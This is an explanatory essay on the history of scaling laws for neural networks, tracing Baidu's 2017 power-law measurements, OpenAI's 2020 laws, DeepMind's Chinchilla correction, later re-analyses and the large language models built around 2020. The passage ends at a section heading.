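In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google pointed out that chips had become faster and networks larger every year since AlexNet, while the standard training set had stayed at about a million ImageNet pictures. Google had an internal collection of 300 million pictures, labelled automatically from web pages and users' behaviour. About a fifth of the labels were wrong; for example, some pictures of tortoises were labelled as tortoiseshell glasses. Four passes through the collection took 50 GPUs two months.

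The extra pictures helped on every task the team tried. A network trained on them and then on ImageNet correctly named 79.2% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 77.5% for one trained on ImageNet alone. Larger networks gained more, with a 152-layer network improving by 3 points at finding objects within a picture and a 50-layer one by 1.87. The benefit had leveled off at around 100 million pictures in an earlier study, but Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small to show further gains.

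They reported that performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. Under a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining error. The two are almost impossible to tell apart over a short range. If ten times the data lowers the error from 66% to 63%, the logarithmic rule predicts 60% after the next tenfold increase and the power law predicts 60.1%. The logarithmic rule must eventually fail as data grows, because it would predict an error below zero.

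### How Baidu made the measurements

*Deep Speech 2* had kept the network the same size while the data grew. Someone with ten times as much data would normally train a larger network, so the Baidu team of 2017 wanted a curve for networks that grew with the data.

For each task, Baidu's researchers started with one or more of the best recent designs and reproduced their published results. They then shuffled the training data and took a series of samples, or shards, each about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on). The largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. They scored every network on the same set of test examples, which they kept separate from the training data.

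They then looked for the best network for each shard. On the smallest, they tried many combinations of depth and width and kept the one with the lowest error on test examples. For the next shard, they guessed how much larger the network should be, trained a range of candidates around that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also adjusted the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each change to its parameters) and the learning rate (how large each change is). They removed some usual protections against overfitting so that a network's size would be a fair measure of how much it could learn. Repeating this for every shard of every dataset took about 50 years of GPU time. The longest single run lasted six weeks.

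The search produced two lines for each task, one showing how the lowest error depends on the amount of data and the other showing how large the best network has to be.

The translation results show why the search mattered. The team first trained a network of 17 million parameters on every shard, then one of 48 million. Both error curves levelled off as the networks ran out of capacity, and each fitted a power law plus a constant, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. These look fairly close to the theoretical −0.5, but they describe only the error above each network's own floor. When the team drew one curve through the results of the best network at each shard size, the straight part was longer and the exponent was only −0.128.

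### Five slopes

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German to English | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Recognising images | Top-1 error | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
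| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents, assuming the error has no lower limit above zero. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's top-ranked category is wrong.

All the exponents in the table are well short of −0.5, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain them. They suspected that the slope depends on the structure of the task. Dario Amodei, who had worked on *Deep Speech 2* and later co-founded Anthropic, has offered what he called pure speculation about why performance on language improves smoothly (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). In his account, text contains patterns that range from common to rare, such as very common words, the agreement of nouns and verbs, and the way a paragraph develops its theme. A small network learns the common patterns, and a larger one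 also learns rarer ones. If the number of patterns falls smoothly as they get rarer, the improvement will be smooth too.

The straight line covers only the middle part of the full curve. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. With the ImageNet contest's 1,000 categories, this lasted until there were about 25 pictures per category. Below that, the loss was around 6.9, the value for giving every category the same probability. In the power-law region that follows, each new example teaches the network something it can apply to other examples. The curve must eventually flatten because some error is irreducible. Some labels are wrong, and often nobody could know which word a writer will choose next. The Baidu team saw this floor in toy problems but not in any of the real tasks.

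The best networks also grew more slowly than the data. For the two-layer word models, the best number of parameters was proportional to the amount of text raised to the power 0.69, so ten times as much text needed a network about 4.9 times as large. For images the power was 0.573, so ten times as much data needed a network about 3.7 times as large. The team tested too few sizes of speech network to say much about them.

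### Better designs moved the line without tilting it

The word models were LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which pass information from one word to the next in different ways, yet their curves were nearly parallel. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, at every amount of data. In speech, *Deep Speech 2* had an exponent of −0.299, and a newer design based on attention had one of −0.296. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, lowered the character models' loss by about 5% and left the slope almost the same, but the networks then needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

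A small shift can still be valuable when the slope is shallow. At the character models' exponent, lowering the loss by 5% has the same effect as training on about 1.7 times as much text, while a 5% lower error in speech recognition is equivalent to only about 1.2 times as many recordings.

If the lines really are parallel, researchers can compare designs on small samples and expect the best one to stay ahead on large samples. Cortes and colleagues had warned against doing this because their curves could cross. The Baidu team concluded that it could work, but cautioned that a badly tuned network can look as if it is only guessing even when it has enough data to learn.

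Gundlach and colleagues later found different slopes for LSTMs and transformers. They plotted loss against training compute instead of data, so their result doesn't directly contradict Baidu's. But the Baidu team's language tests used only recurrent networks, so the shared slope they found may hold only within that family of designs.

### Would this have persuaded anyone to scale up language models?

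Judged only by the slopes of the scaling curves, language looks like the worst area to spend money on. Ten times as much data halves the error in speech recognition but reduces the loss in word prediction by only 14%.

Halving the loss of the word models would take 36,000 times as much text. The largest shard had about 0.3 billion words, so this would be roughly 12 trillion words, six times what Google had used for translation in 2007. The best network for that much text would be about 1,400 times larger. Because training compute grows with parameters times tokens, the run would take about 50 million times as many operations, assuming the same number of passes through the text. For images, the same calculation gives about 34 times as many. These estimates are sensitive to the exponent. The team's table lists −0.070 instead of −0.066 for the recurrent highway networks, which would reduce the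 text needed from 36,000 times as much to 20,000 times.

Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate, and that the potential gains were immense if someone could make the slope steeper. They suggested looking at how researchers filter or select training data. They argued in general for bigger datasets and faster computers, but they did not recommend spending huge sums to improve language models while the slope remained shallow.

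Comparing slopes across tasks is also misleading, because the tasks use different error measures. Even for the same image networks, the exponent was −0.309 for top-1 error, −0.350 for loss and −0.488 for top-5 error. A small fall in a language model's loss can be a considerable improvement. For example, reducing a word model's loss by 14% from 4.0 lowers its perplexity from 55 to 31.

The labor needed to produce data matters at least as much as the slope. Speech recordings have to be transcribed, unlike text, and halving Baidu's speech error would have taken about 109,000 more hours of them. The people Baidu paid to transcribe its test sets spent about 27 seconds on each five-second clip. At that rate, transcribing the extra recordings would take one person nearly 300 years of full-time work. Baidu had cheaper methods for some of its data, such as cutting up long recordings that already had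 rough transcripts.

The language results also fit their trend lines most closely of the four tasks. A company considering buying 100 times more computing power might reasonably prefer a small, predictable gain to a larger, unpredictable one. The trillions of words turned out to be obtainable, as Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, a 50-million-fold increase takes about eleven years.

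The curves could not show why a lower loss would be useful. Greg Diamos, one of the nine authors, remembers that language models were then mainly a kind of spell check for speech recognition (Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024)). The Baidu measurements gave no sign that a network that predicted words well enough would start to translate or write programs. A reader in 2017 had good reason to expect steady progress in language modelling, but not much reason to think it would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

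### What the study left out

All the language results come from recurrent networks, because the transformer, released earlier the same year, came too late for a study that had already used decades of GPU time. The team also limited the word models to the 10,000 most common words of the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose full vocabulary has nearly 800,000, and replaced the rest with a marker for an unknown word. This reduced the computation needed for training but removed most of the rare words, which are the hardest to predict, so the slope for complete text might well be different.

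The curves also stop early, because the word models used at most 40% of the benchmark and the character models at most 4%. The team often ran out of GPU memory when they tried the largest networks on the largest shards. Splitting the work over more chips would have helped, but they would have had to rewrite much of their software.

On the larger shards, the results drifted above the power-law line, starting at about 10% of the benchmark for word models and 2% for character models. The researchers took this as a sign of poor tuning, so they searched harder for good batch sizes and learning rates, and closed much of the gap. They were probably right, since large networks are harder to train. But they searched hardest where the results disagreed with the power law, which makes the final fit look a little better than it would have after an equally thorough search on every shard.

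The study also had no law for training compute. The team varied the size of the network only to find the best one for each amount of data. The Baidu curves do not show how a laboratory with a fixed budget should divide it between a larger network and more text. OpenAI's 2020 formulas addressed that question for transformers. Hestness and colleagues saw that their two lines could be combined to estimate the computation needed for a given accuracy. They suggested that chip designers use the lines to work out what a faster chip would be worth, but they did not publish an estimate of the computation needed for any of their tasks.

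### Who deserves the credit?

Diamos traces the discovery to an earlier project. According to Nutanix, he recalls that Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the speech team, ran the system with many different settings. One of the plots seemed to show a simple relation between accuracy, the amount of data and the size of the network. After *Deep Speech 2* succeeded, Diamos took over a group of about 40 researchers and had them try to reproduce the effect. They spent about a year on it and "absolutely could not break it". Diamos adds that Amodei, then a colleague, understood the implications especially well and took the idea into GPT-2 at OpenAI.

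Amodei recalls that when he joined Baidu in late 2014, new to AI, he wondered what would happen if the speech network had more layers and more data. The network kept getting better as both increased. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues had an informal sense of this, but "I didn't measure things precisely in those days". At first he thought the pattern might be a quirk of speech recognition.

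Amodei left Baidu before its big study came out, so he could not simply have carried the company's results on language to OpenAI. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) says he joined Baidu in November 2014, later spent ten months at Google, and started at OpenAI in 2016. A Chinese profile, Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (2026) ("Baidu's fiercest former employee"), says he left Baidu at the end of 2015. The study came out two years after that, and neither he nor Engel is among its authors. Diamos remembers it as a 2016 paper, which makes the gap look shorter than it was.

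Amodei could have taken the speech results with him, and they were more exact than his own account suggests. *Deep Speech 2*, which lists him first among 34 authors in alphabetical order, reported a power law in the amount of data in December 2015. He has told Big Technology that the "very smooth trends" of that period had a big impact on him. Perhaps other team members made the measurements and he remembers only the impression they left.

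It is hard to say how much those trends influenced what Amodei did at OpenAI, because he has given several dates for when he became convinced of scaling. On the podcast he said that language clicked for him when he saw the results of GPT-1, which he placed in 2017, although OpenAI released that model in 2018. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he attributed his confidence in scaling to GPT-2 and mentioned Baidu only as a place where he had worked on speech. He has also said that Ilya Sutskever may have reached similar views before he did. Diamos may still be right, but these accounts suggest that the speech curves made Amodei receptive to the idea of scaling and that language models later persuaded him of it.

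The podcast set off a debate, described in Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, over whether a Chinese company had laid the theoretical groundwork for large models before OpenAI's 2020 paper. The claim was still current in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. The next day, Huxiu called the results of *Deep Speech 2* an early form of the scaling laws and said that accuracy rose along a smooth curve as the network, the data and the computation grew together. The paper's experiments were narrower than Huxiu's description, because they changed the amount of data and the size of the network separately.

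Baidu was clearly the first to show that power laws hold across several kinds of task, including language, when the network grows with the data. Bell Labs had already fitted a power law to a neural network's errors and used one for prediction in 1993. Baidu paid for the work, but it is not obvious that the credit belongs to China, because the laboratory that started it was in California and Ng had recruited its staff largely from American universities and companies.

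The Baidu and OpenAI results are not fully independent, because Amodei worked at Baidu's laboratory and co-wrote OpenAI's paper. This makes them somewhat weaker evidence that scaling laws were bound to be found. Still, the Baidu group finished its study without him, and Google's image experiments, which originated separately, had similar results.

Baidu had its measurements more than two years before OpenAI published its own, but OpenAI built GPT-3. Trouble inside Baidu may be part of the reason. Big Technology reports that managers fought over the laboratory's increasingly valuable technology, that interference from powerful people in China drove researchers away, and that the laboratory eventually fell apart. By its account, the decline began before OpenAI was founded in 2015. But Diamos remembers the team growing after the speech project, and some members were still publishing from Baidu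 at the end of 2017, so the collapse must have been slower than Big Technology's report suggests.

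## What did OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws add?

A laboratory could use Baidu's 2017 curves to estimate how far extra data would reduce error, but not to predict how well a particular network would do on a particular dataset, or what a given amount of computation would achieve. In September 2019, researchers at MIT, York University and Harvard published a formula for predicting error from network size and dataset size together. OpenAI followed in January 2020 with a law relating error to computation and a rule for dividing computation between network size and data. GPT-3 worked even though the rule was wrong, and DeepMind corrected the rule two years after OpenAI published it.

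### One formula for size and data

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the size of the network and the amount of data together. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, they trained a transformer at seven sizes on six amounts of text and fitted a single formula to all 42 results. Leaving out an adjustment for networks that do no better than guessing, it is

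error = a ÷ nᵅ + b ÷ mᵝ + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. A larger network can shrink only b ÷ mᵝ, and more data can shrink only a ÷ nᵅ, so the error levels off if only one of them grows. Baidu's translation networks of 17 and 48 million parameters had levelled off as they were given more data.

The group also fitted the formula to small networks and used it to predict the results of larger ones. On WikiText-103 and ImageNet, the predictions came within about 5% of the full-size results, using networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data.

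This took much less computation than Baidu's search for the best network at every step, because Rosenfeld and colleagues mostly made each layer wider and left every other setting alone. But settings chosen for one size may work badly at another. Their largest language model also had only 41 million parameters, when OpenAI had already announced a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion.

Kaplan and colleagues describe this paper as very recent work with a similar formula. In a footnote, they say it appeared after they had completed their own. If the footnote is right, two groups independently found much the same relation within a few months, one of them using a university's resources.

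### Three laws from OpenAI

The OpenAI team worked on a far larger scale, with transformers of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from an enlarged version of WebText, the web pages that Reddit users had approved of. The team found three power laws:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ parameters)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ tokens)⁰·⁰⁹⁵

loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ ÷ operations)⁰·⁰⁵⁰

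Each law holds only when nothing else is in short supply. The parameter law describes a network trained on plenty of text until it almost stops improving. The data law describes a large network trained on limited text until its loss on test text stops falling. The compute law describes a network trained with a fixed number of operations, at the best size for that number. The large constant in each formula is the amount of parameters, data or compute at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1. These constants depend on the choice of tokens and have no deeper meaning.

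For a network of 1.5 billion parameters, 8.8 × 10¹³ divided by 1.5 × 10⁹ is about 58,700, and raising this to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. Doubling the network to 3 billion parameters lowers the loss by 5%, to 2.19, and the perplexity from 10 to 8.9.

| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss with 10 times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | 9,000 times |
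| Tokens | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |

The data exponent is almost the same as Baidu's for predicting characters, so the transformer had not made language a cheap thing to improve.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss within wide limits. A network with 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape of 48 layers, each 1,600 wide. A lab could therefore enlarge a transformer without first searching for a new design.

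The team also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that Baidu had used, on the same text. LSTMs predicted the tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but predicted later tokens less well. Baidu's word models could hardly have shown this difference, because their training text had its sentences in random order.

### What a larger run would buy

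The compute law was the most useful of the three for anyone paying for chips. OpenAI's formula predicts a loss of 2.35 for 10²¹ operations, 2.10 for 10²², 1.87 for 10²³, and 1.76 for the 3.14 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is a long extrapolation, since training the study's largest network on its standard schedule would have taken less than 1/200 of GPT-3's computation. Brown and colleagues later reported that the trend had continued up to GPT-3 with only small deviations.

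Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget between a larger network and more training. They fitted a formula with two parts:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ ÷ parameters)⁰·⁰⁷⁷ + (2,100 ÷ updates)⁰·⁷⁶

An update changes all the parameters once, after one batch of examples. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network reduces the size part but gets fewer updates, which increases the training part. The loss is lowest when the training part is about a tenth of the size part, which is the ratio of the two exponents. So the way to reach a given loss with the least computation is to train a very large network and stop early, while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

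Researchers usually trained for much longer. The paper takes stopping at a loss 2% above the network's final level as typical. It calculates that a network 2.7 times as large, stopped at 10% above its own final level, would reach the same loss with 65% less computation and about an eighth as many updates.

Under the resulting rule, the best number of parameters grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens to the power 0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should train a network 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Nearly all the extra text could go into larger batches, so the number of updates would grow by only about 7%. Updates have to happen one after another, but the work within each update can be spread over many GPUs, so a laboratory could use the extra compute by adding chips, without waiting much longer for the result.

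### Ten times the parameters, but how much more text?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the Baidu study and a 2019 follow-up by some of the same researchers as perhaps the closest work to their own. They note, however, that data had to grow faster than the network in Baidu's results, while in OpenAI's it could grow more slowly.

| Study | What the rule is for | Text for a network 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
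| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Matching the best network to a given dataset | 28 times as much |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Avoiding overfitting | 5.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Dividing a fixed compute budget | 2.3 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Dividing a fixed compute budget | 10 times |

These numbers measure somewhat different things. The Baidu team looked for the network that did best on each amount of data, however long it took to train. Its figure of 28 follows from the exponent of 0.69 for the two-layer word models. OpenAI's figure of 5.5 is how much more text a larger network needs to keep a shortage of data from noticeably raising its loss. Only the two rules for dividing a budget directly contradict each other.

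Baidu's team had also removed some protections against overfitting, while OpenAI's team used dropout and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. This difference and the change from recurrent networks to transformers may each explain part of the gap between 28 and 5.5.

OpenAI's two rules also conflicted. A laboratory that followed the budget rule would add text too slowly to prevent overfitting, and eventually the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this would happen at around 9 × 10²³ operations, less than three times the total used to train GPT-3, with a network of about a trillion parameters. They warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that their laws must break down by that point, and speculated that a model there might have learned all the reliable information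 in text.

### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained networks of many sizes with each. For every budget, the final loss fell as network size increased, then rose. Networks below the best size had too few parameters, and those above it used up the budget before they had trained on enough text.

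The best model size grew with training compute raised to the power 0.49. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. One of those two methods fitted a formula with a term for model size, a term for data and a constant, the same basic form that Rosenfeld's group had used in 2019.

DeepMind then tested the rule at full scale. It had already trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of computation, it trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. It needed about a quarter as much computation as Gopher to generate each token.

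The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser, which they found improved the results, and they warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. They compared only two models at this scale. But the difference was large, and they had predicted its direction from the 400 smaller runs.

DeepMind's rule also removes most of the conflict between OpenAI's laws. If the amount of text grows as compute to the power 0.5, the data law allows the loss to fall with an exponent of 0.0475, almost the same as the compute law's 0.050. The supposed limit on what models could learn from text therefore came largely from OpenAI's faulty budget rule. Training Grok 4 has since used more than 500 times as much computation as the point where OpenAI's laws came into conflict.

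Many developers now far exceed DeepMind's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B, for example, trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. This takes more training compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it.

### Where OpenAI's rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, because smaller updates near the end reduce the loss. OpenAI had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for every network. When its researchers measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there, and short runs seemed less effective than they were.

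In 2024, two groups tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the difference. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues copied OpenAI's main settings and then changed them one after another. They did more than 900 runs on two datasets, with networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

| Change, each added to the ones above unless noted | Exponent for the best network size |
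|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate on a schedule fitted to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each network, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

(OpenAI's measured exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.)

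The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left it out when counting operations, which made little difference for large networks but missed about 90% of the operations in the smallest. The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest networks should have used in all of their training, so those networks needed extra text to complete it. OpenAI's batches of about half a million tokens were also too large for small networks, leaving time for only a few hundred updates.

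Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI excluded the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, because the results then lay closer to a single line. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up about 5% of a network with a billion other parameters, but half of a network with 10 million. They used DeepMind's fitted formula to simulate networks in OpenAI's range of sizes, then counted parameters as OpenAI had. Although the simulated networks followed DeepMind's rule, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's published 0.73.

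The two groups disagree about how much each cause contributed, partly because one was explaining the raw exponent and the other the corrected one. They agree that the problem was in the small networks. Porian and colleagues found that better settings lowered the loss a lot in small runs and hardly at all in larger ones, so poor settings change the slope of the fitted line. A laboratory that extrapolates from small runs therefore has to tune those carefully too.

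### A mistake GPT-3 could afford

According to Porian and colleagues, OpenAI's scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, fewer than the roughly 300 to 500 billion that the law recommends for its compute budget, depending on the batch size. DeepMind's rule would have given it about 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

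DeepMind's formula gives a rough estimate that a run with a better balance of model size and data could have reached the same loss as GPT-3 with about 40% to 60% of the computation. This range covers both DeepMind's original constants and the corrected ones from a later re-analysis that Pearce and Song list. At Amazon's list prices, the better balance would have saved $3–4.5 million out of roughly $7.6 million. At the recent rate of growth in training compute, a laboratory makes up for that much wasted computation in about six months or less.

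Training a network somewhat larger or smaller than the best size took only modestly more computation, because loss changes fairly slowly near that size. OpenAI's formulas, which underestimate the value of more training text, still imply that a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more computation to reach the same loss.

An accurate scaling law was therefore not a precondition for GPT-3. A laboratory with no budget rule could have picked a model size within a factor of three or four of the best and trained a similar model at perhaps twice the cost. The belief that loss would keep falling mattered much more, because without it there was little reason to start such an expensive run. Baidu's curves already gave some support for that belief. OpenAI's gave more, because they covered transformers and a much wider range of sizes, and quantified the gain from a given budget.

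The faulty rule probably did more damage afterwards. The field accepted Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that "big models may be more important than big data", and in 2021 and early 2022 several companies trained networks of 137 to 530 billion parameters on no more than 300 billion tokens. DeepMind estimated that a network of 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 40 times what the largest of these networks received.

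### Why the lines are straight, and where they bend

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain any of their laws, and said this made it hard to know when to trust them. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying mechanics.

The curves may reflect noise in the data, such as wrong labels and unpredictable words. In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) tested a case without noise. He had one network label a set of pictures and trained others to copy its answers. Some of these were big enough to match the original exactly, so zero error was possible in principle. Their errors still followed the formula from 2019 and stayed well above zero. At least part of the pattern must therefore come from the networks' difficulty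 in learning.

In very large models, loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* They looked at where a model ranks the correct token among all possible tokens, and split the loss into three parts. The first measures how widely those ranks are spread, and shrinks as the model learns to put the correct token at or near the top. The second depends on how closely the model's probabilities match its own pattern of errors, and the third on how much probability it gives to correct tokens overall. Across 32 models, only the first part reliably followed a power law. It makes up most of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, so the total loss gradually departs from the power law.

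The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Over all 32 models, the rank-based part fitted a power law only slightly better than the ordinary loss did on each of three datasets, and for two families of models on one dataset the ordinary loss fitted better. A simpler explanation for much of the bend is that the unpredictability of text sets a floor on the loss. OpenAI's laws leave this floor out, while DeepMind's formula puts it at about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on who fits it. As the loss approaches the floor, a power law without one will predict too much improvement.

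Researchers are still adjusting the formula. DeepMind's version adds the effects of size and data, so the benefit of more text is the same for a small network as for a large one. In OpenAI's version, the two effects interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines OpenAI's interaction with DeepMind's exponents. On one full set of training runs, the new formula had about a third of the error of DeepMind's when predicting larger networks, and less than half when predicting longer training. It was barely better for the most distant predictions. The standard formulas are good enough to plan the next run but become less reliable the further a laboratory extrapolates.

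### From lower loss to new abilities

None of these laws predicts what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still needed to find out whether lower loss improved performance on useful tasks. They thought smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely loss and benchmark performance are connected. On Wikipedia text, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference of about 4% in loss. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU overall, but did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Someone who knew only the two losses could have guessed which model was better overall, but not how much better it was or in which subjects.

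In 2020, a laboratory could forecast GPT-3's loss fairly well before training it, but could only guess whether the model would translate or do arithmetic from a few examples. GPT-2 had given some encouragement, since it could already attempt a few tasks without being trained for them. OpenAI spent money on GPT-3 betting that these abilities would come with lower loss, although no scaling law predicted that they would.

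The link between loss and ability has since become a policy question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of falling loss and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and agree on safety standards. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 with Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers now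 rely on that stage to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems.

This later training has become a large part of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. The timing alone does not prove the cause, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 analysis of models that anyone can download, gives a more direct comparison. Among models with the same perplexity before the later training, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, the scaling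 laws of 2020 now account for only about half of the improvement in what models can do.

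## Who else was building large language models around 2020?

By the time OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had each trained language models with billions of parameters. Google had used about a third as much compute to train a single chatbot as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Over the next two years, companies in China, South Korea, Israel, Britain and the United States built models about as large as GPT-3 or larger. How much these projects reveal about what would have happened without OpenAI depends on where each team got the idea.

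| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens, with repeats | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Feb 2019 | 1.5 billion | — | — | — | See which tasks a model learns from plain text |
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | Sept 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 2% | Provide tools for training large models |
| T5 (Google) | Oct 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 4.1 × 10²² | 13% | Compare ways of adapting a model to new tasks |
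| Meena (Google) | Jan 2020 | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 36% | Chat about anything |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | Feb 2020 | 17 billion | 157 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 5% | Improve Microsoft's products |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | Test whether larger models learn better from a few examples |
| GShard (Google) | June 2020 | 600 billion | — | 1.3 × 10²² | 4% | Translate 100 languages into English |

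Google measured the compute of its own models and published the results in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). The figures for Nvidia and Microsoft are calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute. A dash marks any figure that is missing or uncertain.

### GPT-2 and its first copies

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of the company's 2018 model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. GPT-2 set records on several tests of text prediction without training on the text those tests came from. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though far less well than specialised systems. OpenAI expected these abilities to improve with more compute and data, and noted that others had published similar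 hypotheses.

OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and they soon did. In May 2019, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs followed with another that summer. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When OpenAI released the full version that November, others had already released larger models.

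Nvidia built the largest copy, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) describe in *Megatron-LM* as similar to GPT-2. They wanted to show a simple way to split a transformer's matrices between GPUs, and they published the code, which served Nvidia's interests because it sells GPUs. At the speed they reported, 512 GPUs could have trained the model in about a week. They also found that enlarging BERT, Google's 2018 model, made it worse until they rearranged some of the steps within each layer, so the wrong design could produce discouraging results even for a team that believed in scale.

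### T5 and a chatbot called Meena

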